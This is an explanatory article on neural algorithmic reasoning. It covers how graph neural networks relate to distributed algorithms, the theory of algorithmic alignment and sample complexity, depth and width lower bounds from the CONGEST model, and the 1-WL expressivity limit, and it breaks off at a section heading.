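# Neural algorithmic reasoning: graph neural networks built to follow distributed algorithms

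## Graph neural networks and distributed algorithms: the background

Neural algorithmic reasoning is a branch of machine learning that trains neural networks to carry out classical algorithms, such as those that find the shortest route between two points in a graph. Most of the work uses graph neural networks (GNNs). A GNN keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each node of a graph and repeatedly updates it using the vectors of neighbouring nodes. Computer scientists had long studied similar computations in distributed algorithms, where many machines solve a problem together by exchanging messages over the links between them. The two are similar enough that a designer can build a GNN that follows the steps of a known distributed algorithm.

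### Graphs, machines and rounds

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each joining two nodes. *Reasoning Algorithmically in Graph Neural Networks* (Numeroso, 2024) gives the example of social networks, where people are nodes and their connections are edges. Biologists draw the interactions between proteins in the same way. Two nodes are neighbours if an edge joins them, and the distance between two nodes is the smallest number of edges, or hops, on a path between them. The diameter of the graph is the largest distance between any two nodes. A large graph can have a small diameter. A thousand computers all wired to one central switch form a graph of diameter two, while five computers wired in a row form a graph of diameter four.

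In a distributed algorithm, the nodes of the graph are processors and the edges are communication links. Aspnes (2020), in *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems*, models each processor as a local state plus a rule that maps the current state and incoming messages to a new state and outgoing messages. In the synchronous version, all processors run in lockstep. In each round, every processor computes and sends its messages, and then the links deliver them. Each processor has access only to its own input, its own state and the messages its neighbours have sent, not to a map of the whole graph.

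Information therefore moves one hop per round, so a node's output after three rounds can depend only on what lies within three hops of it. Loukas (2019), in *What graph neural networks cannot learn*, restates the standard consequence that once the number of rounds exceeds the diameter, every node can base its decision on the entire graph. That holds in the LOCAL model, where messages can be any length. The CONGEST model caps the length of each message, and many tasks then take longer. The number of rounds and the total number of messages, called the message complexity, both matter throughout.

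### The message-passing update

The standard GNN, or message-passing network, performs the following update at every node $v$ in every round $t$. The notation is that of Mathys, Grötschla and colleagues (2023), in *Flood and Echo Net*:

$$a_v^{t} = \text{AGGREGATE}\big(\{\{\,x_u^{t} : u \in N(v)\,\}\}\big)$$

$$x_v^{t+1} = \text{UPDATE}\big(x_v^{t},\, a_v^{t}\big)$$

Here $x_v^t$ is the vector at node $v$ after $t$ rounds, and $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. The double braces mark a multiset, an unordered collection that can contain the same vector more than once. In the first line, a function called the aggregator combines the neighbours' vectors into one, usually by taking their sum, mean, maximum or minimum. The second line computes the node's new vector from its old one and the combined message.

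Repeating the update can carry out an algorithm. For example, suppose each node stores a single number, 1 at one chosen node and 0 everywhere else. AGGREGATE takes the maximum over the neighbours, and UPDATE takes the larger of that maximum and the node's own number. The 1 then spreads by one hop per round. On a row of five nodes with the chosen node at one end, every node holds a 1 after four rounds. On a row of a hundred nodes, the same two functions need 99 rounds, and after four rounds 95 nodes still hold a 0.

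Wattenhofer, who works on distributed computing at ETH Zurich, describes graph neural networks and distributed algorithms with the same sentence: in each synchronous round, every node sends a message to its neighbours. The differences in the table come from Wattenhofer's slides, *Graph Neural Networks as Application of Distributed Algorithms*.

| | Distributed algorithm | Graph neural network |
| --- | --- | --- |
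| Origin of the local rule | A person designs it | Training sets its parameters |
| What tells nodes apart | Usually unique identifiers | Usually feature vectors |
| Incoming messages | Separate, one per neighbour | Combined by the aggregator |
| Typical problems | Colouring, routing | Classifying nodes, edges or graphs |

The row on incoming messages matters most for design. A processor can treat the message from its left-hand neighbour differently from the one on its right, whereas a node in a standard GNN receives only the combined messages. Loukas nevertheless proved that the two models have equal power if the GNN's functions are expressive enough and every node has a unique identifier. Sato, Yamada and Kashima (2019), in *Approximation Ratios of Graph Neural Networks for Combinatorial Problems*, proved a similar result for algorithms that run for a constant number of rounds, showing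 that each of three classes of GNN corresponds to its own class of distributed algorithm. These theorems establish which functions a GNN can represent, but not whether training will find them.

In practice, UPDATE is a small neural network, and a second network often transforms each neighbour's vector before the aggregator combines the vectors. Training sets the numerical parameters of these networks. The graph is part of each input, and the designer fixes the schedule, meaning which nodes send in each round and how many rounds there are.

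All nodes share the same functions, so the number of parameters does not depend on the size of the graph. A GNN trained on 20-node graphs will run unmodified on a 20,000-node graph, though its answers may be wrong. Sharing functions also makes the training problem smaller. In *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks*, Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues (2026) train the rule of a single node from a list of elementary instructions. In their construction, the length of this list is constant or grows logarithmically with the size of the largest permitted graph. An ordinary feedforward network would need the entire graph as one long input vector, and its list of instructions would grow linearly or even quadratically with the number of nodes.

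### Broadcast and convergecast

Suppose an administrator at one computer wants to count the machines in an unmapped network. The usual method has two stages. In the broadcast, or flooding, the administrator's machine (the origin) sends a message to its neighbours. Each machine that receives the message for the first time records the sender and passes the message on to its own neighbours. In the convergecast, or echo, the outermost machines each send the number 1 back to the machine that first sent them the message. Every other machine waits for all the reports due to it, adds them up, adds 1 for itself and sends the total back in the same way. The total at the origin is the number of machines.

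According to Aspnes, the broadcast in a synchronous network reaches every node within a number of rounds equal to the diameter, and each edge carries at most one copy of the message in each direction. In the convergecast, every node except the origin sends exactly one message. The same pattern can compute totals and averages of any values the nodes hold if other functions replace the sum.

Counting also shows why the schedule needs as much thought as the functions. Suppose three nodes in a row each hold a 1, and every node adds its neighbours' numbers to its own in every round, as a naive message-passing network might. The numbers become 2, 3, 2 and then 5, 7, 5. The middle node happens to hold the correct count, 3, after the first round, but then overshoots because it adds the same contributions again. The convergecast avoids this by having each node report only once and in one direction.

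The standard schedule also sends many unnecessary messages. On the row of a hundred nodes, it sends 19,602 messages over 99 rounds, one in each direction along each of the 99 edges per round, while flooding needs at most 198 in total. Mathys and colleagues built their GNN, the Flood and Echo Net, around a flooding wave that travels out from an origin and back.

### Training on small inputs, testing on large ones

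A classical algorithm comes with a guarantee, which *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Veličković and Blundell, 2021) describes as a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. For example, given any finite list of integers, a sorting algorithm returns the same integers in ascending order. A neural network trained to sort has no such guarantee, even for lists of the lengths it was trained on. However, neural networks can adapt to untidy data that no algorithm accepts as it stands. Neural algorithmic reasoning aims to give networks some of the reliability of algorithms, so that a network trained on small inputs learns a procedure that also works on large ones. Mathys and colleagues compare this to multiplication, which people learn on small numbers and can then apply to numbers of any length.

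The training procedure adjusts the network's parameters using a training set of example inputs with their correct outputs. The test set consists of examples that the procedure never used. In most of machine learning, both sets come from the same source, and a good test score means that the network has done more than memorise. Size generalisation is a stricter requirement that the network give correct results on graphs larger than any in the training set.

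In *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019) designed an experiment that much later work follows. They trained on 20-node graphs of seven kinds, including grids, trees and random graphs, with 100 graphs of each kind, and tested on graphs of 20, 50 and 100 nodes. They kept the training graphs small because programmers also work out algorithms by hand on small graphs and expect them to work on all graphs. One task was to predict, for each node, the previous node on the shortest path from a source. With mean aggregation, the GNN got 93.2% of these right on 20-node graphs and 43.9% on 100-node graphs. With max aggregation, it got 96.8% and 88.8%.

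If tested only on graphs of the training size, both networks would have seemed usable, with accuracies less than four points apart. On larger graphs, the gap was 45 points. Even the better network gave about eleven wrong answers in a graph of a hundred nodes, where the algorithm gives none.

The number of rounds has to grow with the graph too, as the row of a hundred nodes showed. An ordinary deep network has a fixed number of layers, each with its own parameters, so it cannot run for more rounds than it has layers. Veličković and colleagues instead used a single processor, a GNN applied once per step of the algorithm, for as many steps as the input needs.

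### How the field developed

Veličković's essay *Neural algorithmic reasoning* (2023), in The Gradient, traces the work to a seemingly inconsequential question in 2019, whether neural networks can learn to execute classical algorithms. Veličković and colleagues trained GNNs on the recorded intermediate states of such algorithms, later called hints, as well as on the final answers. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) explains that hints are meant to push the network towards the rule that leads from one step to the next, rather than a direct mapping from input to answer.

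In the same year, Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) proposed an explanation for why GNNs suit this kind of task in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*. Their main example is the Bellman-Ford algorithm for shortest paths, which repeatedly updates each node's distance from the source. Each update adds every neighbour's current distance to the length of the connecting edge and keeps the smallest sum. A GNN's structure already includes the loops over rounds and neighbours, so the network only has to learn the update. A network without that structure has to learn the loops from examples as well. They called the fit between a network's structure and an algorithm's "algorithmic alignment" and proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a better fit lowers a bound on the number of training examples needed.

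Veličković and Blundell named the field in 2021 and proposed a way to apply it to real problems. An encoder network converts the input into vectors, a processor network works on the vectors, and a decoder network turns the result into an answer. The builder first trains all three on artificial inputs, using the algorithm's outputs as the correct answers, then freezes the processor's weights and trains a new encoder and decoder on raw data, such as live traffic readings for a route planner.

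An obvious objection to the plan is that anyone who wants an algorithm's output should run the algorithm. One reviewer told Veličković, "I am just not sure that this research should even exist." Veličković concedes that no learned copy will beat the original at its own task, but argues that a copy is valuable because it can take inputs the original cannot. Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026) make a more modest case in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* They study graph algorithms as a controlled setting for learning and size generalisation, and do not intend the network to replace a classical solver where one exists.

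For several years the evidence was mostly experimental, and some of it still is. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning for Graph Saddle Point Problems* (2026) reports that a network built to mirror PDHG, an optimisation method, found better starting points on large graphs than two standard GNNs did. Researchers have also begun to prove results. Wittig and colleagues set out conditions under which training on small instances provably gives approximately correct behaviour on inputs of any size. Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues proved that, with high probability, a trained GNN can execute flooding, breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford without error. They assume infinitely wide networks, limited numerical precision and a cap on the number of neighbours per node.

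### The decisions in building such a network

Someone who wants a GNN to follow a distributed algorithm faces a series of choices, and the early ones constrain the later ones.

1. Should a matching structure help at all? The argument from alignment presupposes an exact algorithm made of steps that are each easy to learn.
2. Can a message-passing network compute the task? If all nodes start out identical, no number of rounds lets them tell a ring of six from a ring of seven, because every node receives the same messages in both. Marking one node as the origin removes that obstacle.
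3. Which aggregator and update function match one step of the algorithm? Flooding needs a maximum, counting a sum and Bellman-Ford a minimum.
4. Which nodes should send, and when? They may all send in every round, or in a wave out from an origin and back, or in no common rhythm.
5. What should the network train on? The builder has to choose between final answers alone and hints as well, and has to pick the training graphs, on which any guarantee for larger graphs depends.
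6. How well does it do on larger graphs? Accuracy per node and accuracy per graph can differ widely. If 99% of nodes are right and errors fall independently, only about 37% of hundred-node graphs are right throughout.
7. Does the trained network run the intended algorithm? Correct answers on the test graphs may come from a shortcut that fails elsewhere.
8. Is the network worth using, given that the algorithm itself may be available, exact and cheaper to run?

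## Deciding whether a matching structure should reduce the training data needed

Xu and colleagues argue that any advantage of a GNN built like an algorithm comes from needing fewer training examples. They rule out a difference in what the networks they compare can compute. Their inputs are sets of objects, each described by a vector, such as treasures with a location, a value and a colour.

They compare three designs. A plain feedforward network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), takes all the vectors joined into one long vector. Deep Sets, a design by Zaheer and colleagues, applies one small MLP to each object, adds up the results and passes the sum to another small MLP. With $\phi$ for the first MLP, $\rho$ for the second and $X_1, \dots, X_\ell$ for the objects, the answer is

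$$\rho\big(\phi(X_1) + \dots + \phi(X_\ell)\big)$$

The GNN treats the objects as nodes and joins every pair by an edge. In round $k$, a small MLP, written $\psi^{(k)}$, processes each pair of objects, and the sum of the results for object $i$ becomes its new vector $h_i^{(k)}$:

$$h_i^{(k)} = \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} \psi^{(k)}\big(h_i^{(k-1)}, h_j^{(k-1)}\big)$$

After the last round, the GNN adds up the node vectors and a final MLP turns the sum into an answer.

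### What the networks can represent

Xu and colleagues prove that a GNN of any depth can approximate any continuous function of a set, as long as the order of the objects does not matter, the set has a maximum size and the vectors stay within a bounded region. They also prove that for every GNN there is a plain network that can represent everything the GNN can. In this plain network, one block of layers computes the results for all pairs side by side, the next adds them up, and further blocks do the same for later rounds. So if two of these networks fit the training data perfectly but one scores far better on the test set, the difference must come from generalisation.

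The plain network need not be absurdly large, either. Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues (2026) show in *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* that generic feedforward networks can emulate many classical algorithms, including shortest paths between all pairs of nodes, using roughly as much computation as the algorithms do. They call approximation power "a baseline rather than a differentiator" and recommend comparing designs on other grounds, such as how they behave in training.

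### Sample complexity and algorithmic alignment

Suppose a training method $\mathcal{A}$ receives $M$ examples, drawn independently from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and labelled by a target function $g$, and returns a function $f$. These $M$ examples are enough for an error of $\epsilon$ with failure probability $\delta$ if, for a new input $x$ from $\mathcal{D}$,

$$\Pr\big(\|g(x) - f(x)\| > \epsilon\big) \le \delta$$

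The sample complexity $C_{\mathcal{A}}(g, \epsilon, \delta)$ is the smallest $M$ for which this holds. For example, with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the trained network must come within 0.1 of the correct value on at least 95% of new inputs from the same distribution.

Alignment applies this measure to the parts of a network. The modules are its small trainable networks, and copies that share their parameters count as one. Functions $f_1, \dots, f_n$ generate $g$ if the whole network computes $g$ once each $f_i$ takes the place of the $i$-th module. The network $(M, \epsilon, \delta)$-algorithmically aligns with $g$ if such functions exist and there are training methods $\mathcal{A}_i$ for the modules with

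$$n \cdot \max_i\, C_{\mathcal{A}_i}(f_i, \epsilon, \delta) \le M$$

A small $M$ means good alignment. The definition multiplies the number of modules by the number of examples needed to learn the hardest one, so a single difficult module is enough to make the alignment poor. For example, if a network has two modules, one learnable from 500 examples and the other from 3,000, then $M$ is 6,000.

Counting the machines in a network by broadcast and convergecast aligns well with a graph neural network. If the designer fixes the schedule, one module has to learn to mark a node as reached, and another has to learn to add 1 to the sum of the incoming reports. Neither task gets harder as the network grows. If the designer leaves the schedule open, a module must also learn to track which reports it has already counted, which increases $M$.

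Finding the best alignment is hard in general. Xu and colleagues compare it to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. But a designer does not need the best alignment, since any alignment with a tolerable $M$ gives a usable bound.

### Why a loop costs more than a step

To put numbers on a module, Xu and colleagues extend a result by Arora and colleagues about very wide two-layer MLPs, started at random and trained by gradient descent. Their Theorem 3.5 covers targets that are sums of powers, $g(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j (\beta_j^\top x)^{p_j}$, where each $p_j$ is 1 or a positive even number. For a target with a single output, the sample complexity is

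$$C_{\mathcal{A}}(g, \epsilon, \delta) = O\!\left(\frac{\sum_j p_j\,|\alpha_j|\,\|\beta_j\|^{p_j} + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

Each term of the target adds to the numerator, so a target with many terms needs many examples.

Take the squared difference of two numbers, $(x-y)^2$. It is a single term with $\beta = (1, -1)$ and $p = 2$, and it adds 4 to the numerator. Now suppose the task is to add up the squared differences over all pairs among $\ell$ objects:

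$$g(S) = \sum_{i,j} (X_i - X_j)^2$$

A GNN can learn the squared difference with one module, which its structure applies to every pair. A plain network has separate weights for each pair, so in effect it has to learn the same function again every time. According to Corollary 3.7, this makes the bound for the plain network larger by a factor of order $\ell^2$. With 10 objects there are 100 ordered pairs. Ten of them compare an object with itself and contribute nothing. The other 90 add 360 to the numerator, compared with 4 for the GNN's module, so the factor is of order 100.

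One step in the proof is questionable. The GNN adds up 100 learned values, so their errors can add up too. Xu and colleagues leave this out of the comparison because, they say, the plain network incurs the same error. However, Theorem 3.5, applied to the plain network, already bounds the error of the whole sum. If the GNN's errors all had the same sign, its module would have to be accurate to $\epsilon/100$, and because the bound on the training data needed grows with $1/\epsilon^2$, that alone would multiply it by 10,000. In practice, errors of opposite sign would partly cancel, but the factor of 100 does depend on leaving out the accumulated error.

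Alignment also depends on which algorithm the network is compared with. If each object is a single number, the same sum equals $2\ell \sum_i X_i^2 - 2\big(\sum_i X_i\big)^2$, which Deep Sets can compute with two easy modules without processing any pairs.

The shortest-path algorithm, Bellman-Ford, takes a minimum in each update. A minimum is not a sum of powers, so Theorem 3.5 covers the algorithm only through smooth approximations. The argument for using GNNs on shortest paths therefore depends more on the intuition about loops and on experiments than on the formula.

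### From the modules to the whole network

Theorem 3.6 carries the result over from the modules to the network. If a network aligns with $g$ at value $M$, the network can learn $g$ from $M$ examples, with an error of $O(\epsilon)$ and a failure probability of $O(\delta)$. The theorem has three assumptions:

- Stability: if the training inputs of a module shift by at most $d$, the values of the function it learns shift by at most $L_0 d$, for some constant $L_0$.
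- Sequential training: the trainer fits the modules one after another. Each module receives the outputs of the modules already trained, but its labels are the correct intermediate values, called auxiliary labels.
- Lipschitz continuity: when the input of a learned function changes by some amount, its output changes by at most a constant $L_1$ times that amount.

The proof bounds the error one module at a time. Suppose the values reaching a module are wrong by at most $e$, both in training and in use. The module's output is then wrong by at most $L_1 e + L_0 e + \epsilon$. The $L_1$ term comes from using the module on a wrong input, the $L_0$ term comes from training it on slightly wrong inputs, and $\epsilon$ is the module's own learning error. For a fixed number of modules, the total error is at most a fixed multiple of $\epsilon$.

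That multiple can be very large. With $L_0 = L_1 = 1$, and ignoring the sums between modules, the bound on the error is $\epsilon$ after one module, $3\epsilon$ after two and $1{,}023\epsilon$ after ten. Jegelka (2022), one of the co-authors, notes in the survey *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* that the O-notation hides the Lipschitz constants, the number of modules and the size of the graph. This seriously limits the bound's use for a broadcast, because the number of sequential steps grows with the graph's diameter. A row of 100 nodes needs 99 rounds, and a bound that can double in every round is too loose to be useful over that many.

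### Four groups of experiments

Xu and colleagues tested the idea on a series of tasks, each with a more structured algorithm than the last. They tuned every model until it fitted its training set perfectly, so the test accuracies measure only generalisation.

The easiest task was to find the difference in value between the most and the least valuable of 25 treasures. After 50,000 training examples, the plain network got 9% of the test cases right and Deep Sets got 96%. When the researchers sorted the treasures by value first, the plain network got 100%. Sorting reduces the task to subtracting the value at one end of the list from the value at the other, so the network no longer has to learn a loop over the treasures.

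Next, the models had to give the colours of the two treasures farthest apart. With six colours, there are 21 possible answers. Deep Sets reached 21% accuracy, while GNNs reached more than 90%. The algorithm has to compare distances between pairs, but Deep Sets process each object separately before summing the results. Xu and colleagues give a short proof of why this makes comparison difficult. Suppose $f(x) + f(y)$ were zero exactly when $x = y$. Setting $y = x$ gives $2f(x) = 0$, so $f$ is zero everywhere, and the sum is then zero for different objects as well. Deep Sets can still represent the comparison with the second MLP, but that MLP then has to learn the loop over pairs.

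The shortest-path task took the form of a game. A trainer has to defeat a particular monster out of ten and may fight weaker ones on the way, and each fight costs the distance travelled times the difference in level. The model predicts the lowest possible total cost. It never receives the cost rule and has to learn it from 200,000 games. Dynamic programming, which builds up a table of answers to smaller versions of a problem, solves the game, and the GNN's rounds can play the part of successive versions of the table:

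$$\text{Answer}[k][i] = \text{DP-Update}\big(\{\text{Answer}[k-1][j] : j = 1, \dots, n\}\big)$$

Only GNNs with at least four rounds generalised well. Bellman-Ford needs seven iterations here, but four rounds gave 94%, close to the 95% from seven. Xu and colleagues explain this with a faster algorithm that searches forward from the start and backward from the goal at the same time, then tries every possible meeting point. Four iterations of this algorithm cover paths of up to eight steps. The explanation is plausible, but they did not examine the trained network to check it.

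They also trained the models on smaller parts of the same data. Doubling the training set from 40,000 to 80,000 games raised the four-round GNN's test accuracy by 23% and Deep Sets' by 0.2%. This measurement comes closest to testing the claim about sample complexity, since it shows how much each design gains from more data.

The last task, subset sum, was to decide whether some subset of six whole numbers between −200 and 200 adds up to zero. GNNs did badly, so Xu and colleagues built Neural Exhaustive Search, which applies the same small network to each of the 63 non-empty subsets and takes the maximum of the results. It reached 98% accuracy. Longer lists require much more computation, since twenty numbers have more than a million subsets.

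Their reason for expecting GNNs to fail is too strong, however. They argue that dynamic programming cannot solve subset sum because the problem is NP-hard, but a textbook dynamic programme does solve it, in time that grows with the size of the numbers. The programme's table has a row for each possible partial sum, whereas the GNN has a node for each of the six numbers. The two structures therefore do not match, but NP-hardness alone does not show that a GNN will fail. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* includes the 0-1 knapsack problem, which is also NP-hard, among the dynamic programmes that GNNs can learn.

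The gap between 9% and 96% could be due to symmetry rather than alignment, because Deep Sets and GNNs both ignore the order of the objects and the plain network does not. Le and Weber (2026) note in *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* that building in symmetry can by itself make learning more data-efficient. Symmetry cannot explain why GNNs beat Deep Sets, or why four rounds work where fewer do not, so those comparisons are stronger evidence for alignment.

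All the GNNs in these experiments also connect every object to every other. Information can reach any node in one round, so the rounds correspond to steps of the algorithm rather than hops across a graph. The results support building in a loop over pairs and a repeated update, but they don't show whether it helps to build in the hop-by-hop spread of information across a sparse graph.

### Upper bounds and real gaps

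Corollary 3.7 compares two upper bounds. An upper bound gives a number of examples that is enough, but the network may need far fewer, so the design with the smaller bound does not necessarily need less data. Proving a gap in the data needed requires a lower bound for the worse design and an upper bound for the better one, on the same task. Jegelka accordingly describes the result as "a gap in upper bounds" in simple cases, and says it supports the experiments.

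This mistake is easy to make elsewhere too. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020) discusses earlier work by Du and colleagues that gave an upper bound for convolutional networks and a lower bound for learning linear classifiers. The bounds applied to different classes of tasks, so they did not prove a gap in sample efficiency. The same paper cites a proof by Wei and colleagues that, on one task, neural networks need fewer examples than neural tangent kernels, a mathematical approximation of very wide networks. Theorem 3.5 relies on that approximation, so a real plain network may need fewer examples than the theorem's bound, and the true gap to the GNN could be smaller than the corollary suggests.

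Le and Weber prove a lower bound on model size, not on the number of training examples. The task is to decide whether a path of at most two edges connects node 1 to node $n$. A two-round loop with a simple rule solves it. A single decision tree that checks one edge at a time needs at least $1.5^{\,n-2}$ leaves, because it can answer "no" only after finding a missing edge on the route through each of the other nodes. For 50 nodes, that is about 280 million leaves. The result shows how much larger a model may need to be without a loop. It does not apply to plain neural networks, which Kratsios and colleagues showed can compute shortest paths at a reasonable size.

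None of these results proves that a plain network needs more examples than a GNN to learn a graph algorithm. Someone choosing a design can measure the difference in data needed by training both networks on increasingly large subsets of the same data, as Xu and colleagues did with the monster game.

### Training in sequence and training end to end

Theorem 3.6 assumes that the trainer has the correct intermediate values and fits one module at a time. End-to-end training, the usual method, adjusts all the parameters at once from the final answers. Xu and colleagues say that these intermediate values are not available in practice, and leave the analysis of end-to-end training to future work. Their own experiments were end-to-end and showed the predicted pattern, so better alignment seems to help there too, though the evidence is empirical.

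The lack of labels is less of a problem for classical algorithms because hints can serve as the auxiliary labels, as they did when Veličković and colleagues trained GNNs on breadth-first search, Bellman-Ford and Prim's algorithm. Xu cites that work in the lecture slides *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* as an experimental test of the theorem's assumptions. The exact guarantee that Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues later proved also depends on training single steps.

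Le and Weber distill a GNN from a large network that has already learned the task, instead of training the GNN from scratch. The GNN they extract has a small decision tree as its update rule. They prove that this works with a number of examples that grows only polynomially, assuming that a linear function can recover simple versions of the algorithm's loop from the large network's internal vectors. However, the running time grows exponentially with the number of nodes, so the method is efficient only for graphs of a fixed size, few rounds and shallow trees.

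Their experiments used a heuristic version that needs less computation, on graphs of six nodes with six rounds. The large network was 100% accurate in both settings, while the extracted GNN was about 90% accurate with trees of depth three and only about 75% with the simpler trees of depth two. A matching structure was not enough to preserve what the large network had learned.

Good alignment means that every step is easy to learn from its own labels. When only the final answers are available, training may still fail to find the steps, which limits any such guarantee. Le and Weber cite a result by Kiani and colleagues that learning GNNs is computationally hard in the worst case, in a standard model where the learner can only obtain correlations between the labels and functions it chooses.

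### Test data like the training data

The definition of sample complexity assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution $\mathcal{D}$ as the training examples. Theorem 3.6 makes the same assumption and also limits the number of objects. A network trained on 20-node graphs could therefore satisfy the theorem's guarantee and still be wrong on every 100-node graph. Jegelka reports a theorem by Yehudai and colleagues showing that if every larger graph contains a node whose surroundings never occur in training, some GNN solves the task perfectly on the training graphs but has an arbitrarily large error on all the larger ones. Wittig and colleagues make the same criticism of existing analyses, including Theorem 3.6, and try to address it with a guarantee for inputs of any size.

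Xu and colleagues' follow-up work adds a requirement for inputs outside the training range. Far from its training data, an MLP with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, behaves almost like a linear function in any given direction. A module that has learned to imitate a minimum on small numbers will therefore tend to go wrong on large ones. The remedy, which Jegelka calls linear algorithmic alignment, is to build the nonlinear operations into the architecture or the input, so that each module only has to learn a linear function. For shortest paths, a GNN that aggregates with a minimum meets this condition, since its module only has to add an edge length to a distance, but the sum-aggregating GNN that scored 94% on the monster game does not.

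## Checking that a message-passing network can compute the task at all

If a network cannot represent a task, more training examples will not help. Xu and colleagues could ignore this problem because their GNNs connected every pair of objects. On a sparse graph, a network can fail because too little information reaches a node, or because nodes that need different answers receive identical inputs. Results from distributed computing let a designer check for both problems before training.

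### LOCAL and CONGEST

In the LOCAL model, all nodes run the same algorithm without failures, and messages can be any size. Each node has a unique identifier and can perform any amount of computation in a round. The CONGEST model is the same, except that each message is limited to $b$ bits.

The cap on message size can matter even when the task concerns a small part of the graph. Suppose the nodes have to detect whether the graph contains a cycle of five nodes. In LOCAL, every node can collect a map of its surroundings in three rounds and search it for the cycle. In CONGEST, the map may be far too large for the messages, and the number of rounds can grow almost in proportion to the size of the graph.

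Loukas's result that GNNs and LOCAL algorithms have equal power implies that a GNN can compute anything a computer can compute about a connected graph, under four conditions:

- Every node has a unique identifier.
- The message and update functions in every layer can carry out any computation.
- The number of rounds is at least the diameter.
- The width, meaning the length of the node vectors, has no limit.

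In the proof, each node merges the edge lists it receives with its own. After as many rounds as the graph's diameter, every node holds the whole graph, and the last update solves the problem. Summing the messages in a GNN loses no information, because the message function can write each neighbour's data into a separate block of a long vector, at a position given by that neighbour's identifier.

However, this construction is a poor design to train. Message passing only delivers the graph, so one update function has to learn the entire task, which makes for very poor alignment. The theorem is more useful for understanding what happens when its conditions fail.

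### From message size to depth and width

Loukas's Theorem 4.1 turns known lower bounds for CONGEST into limits on GNNs. Let $n$ be the number of nodes, $w$ the width of the network and $p$ the number of bits used to store each number. Suppose no CONGEST algorithm with $b$-bit messages solves a problem in fewer than $d$ rounds. Then no GNN with fewer than $d$ layers solves it either, if

$$w \le \frac{b - \log_2 n}{p}$$

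(The printed theorem also excludes depth $d$ itself, but the proof covers only smaller depths.) A GNN's message depends on the sender's vector and identifier, plus information the receiver already has. A CONGEST algorithm can send the vector and identifier, using $wp + \log_2 n$ bits, and the receiver can then compute the message. If those bits fit under the cap, the algorithm can simulate the GNN round by round, so a GNN that used fewer rounds than the lower bound allows would contradict that bound.

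In a graph of 1,024 nodes, an identifier takes 10 bits. With 10-bit numbers and 100-bit messages, the width limit is therefore $(100 - 10)/10 = 9$. If a task needs at least 20 rounds with 100-bit messages, no GNN of width 9 or less can solve it in under 20 rounds. A network of width 10 would need 110-bit messages, so this bound does not exclude it.

A fast CONGEST algorithm, however, does not guarantee an equally fast narrow GNN, because the GNN adds up its incoming messages. The theorem also applies only to networks without a readout, a final function that combines all the node vectors. A sufficiently powerful readout could collect every node's list of neighbours after one round and solve the problem alone.

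Loukas lists bounds for a dozen tasks, including these. They give orders of growth and leave out constant factors.

| Task | Depth $d$ and width $w$ needed in the worst case |
| --- | --- |
| Computing the diameter | $dw$ of order $n/\log n$ |
| Detecting a cycle of a given odd length, five or more | $dw$ of order $n/\log n$ |
| Approximating a weighted shortest path or minimum spanning tree | $d\sqrt{w}$ of order $\sqrt{n}/\log n$ |
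| Finding a minimum vertex cover, with constant width | $d$ of order $n^2/\log^2 n$ |

Many such bounds come from a puzzle about two people, Alice and Bob. Each holds a secret set, recorded as a string of $q$ bits, and they want to know whether the sets share an element. To find out, they must exchange a number of bits proportional to $q$. The proof builds a graph in which Alice's set determines the edges in one half and Bob's set those in the other, so that the answer to the graph problem also reveals whether the sets overlap. If only a few edges join the halves, only a limited number of bits can cross in each round. With a million bits to exchange and 20 connecting edges that carry 100 bits each per round, the exchange takes about 500 rounds. The distance between the halves hardly affects this number, and the graphs behind the diameter bound have a constant diameter.

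The bounds are much more restrictive for some tasks than for others. For a million nodes and a width of 64, ignoring constants, the lower bound is roughly 780 rounds for computing the diameter but only about six for shortest paths, which rules out very little. The shortest-path bound matters mainly for very narrow networks, which can need far more rounds than the graph's diameter even to approximate the answer. Counting nodes by broadcast and convergecast is much easier, since each report is a single number of about $\log_2 n$ bits.

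These are all worst-case results, so a network may still do well on the graphs a user has. To test whether the trade-off appears in training, Loukas trained 240 networks to detect cycles of length four in graphs of 8 to 44 nodes, with 1,000 training graphs and 200 test graphs for each size. Even small networks reached 100% test accuracy on graphs of up to 16 nodes. On larger graphs none got above 95%, and on the largest the best stayed below 80%. Accuracy rose with the product of depth and width, as the theory predicts. But the experiment cannot distinguish networks that are too small from networks that trained badly, and Loukas treats the agreement as qualitative.

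### Anonymous nodes and the 1-WL test

The bounds above assume unique identifiers, which standard GNNs lack. Without them, a second limit applies, however deep and wide the network is. The 1-WL test, also known as colour refinement, describes it exactly. The test starts by giving every node the same colour, or a colour for its input features. In each round, every node gets a new colour that depends on its old one and on the multiset of its neighbours' colours:

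$$c_v^{t+1} = \text{HASH}\big(c_v^{t},\, \{\{\,c_u^{t} : u \in N(v)\,\}\}\big)$$

HASH assigns different colours to different inputs. The test stops when a round no longer splits any group of equally coloured nodes.

On a row of four nodes, the first round separates the two end nodes, which have one neighbour, from the two middle nodes, which have two. Later rounds change nothing, so the test never separates the left end from the right end, and an anonymous GNN always gives both the same output.

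The 1-WL update has the same form as a GNN's, but HASH never loses information, while AGGREGATE and UPDATE may. As a result, no message-passing network can separate two graphs that 1-WL cannot. Sato (2020) recounts this theorem, by Xu, Hu and colleagues and by Morris and colleagues, in *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks*. A sum-aggregating GNN can match 1-WL if node degrees are bounded and there are finitely many possible features.

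This limit is harmless for many graphs. 1-WL separates any two different trees, and its chance of failing on two random graphs goes to zero as they grow. But it fails on regular structures, such as the carbon skeletons of decaprismane and dodecahedrane. Both have 20 atoms with three carbon neighbours each, so 1-WL gives every atom in both the same colour at every step. Grids and rings, which are common test cases for algorithms, have the same kind of regularity.

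### Ports, identifiers and random features

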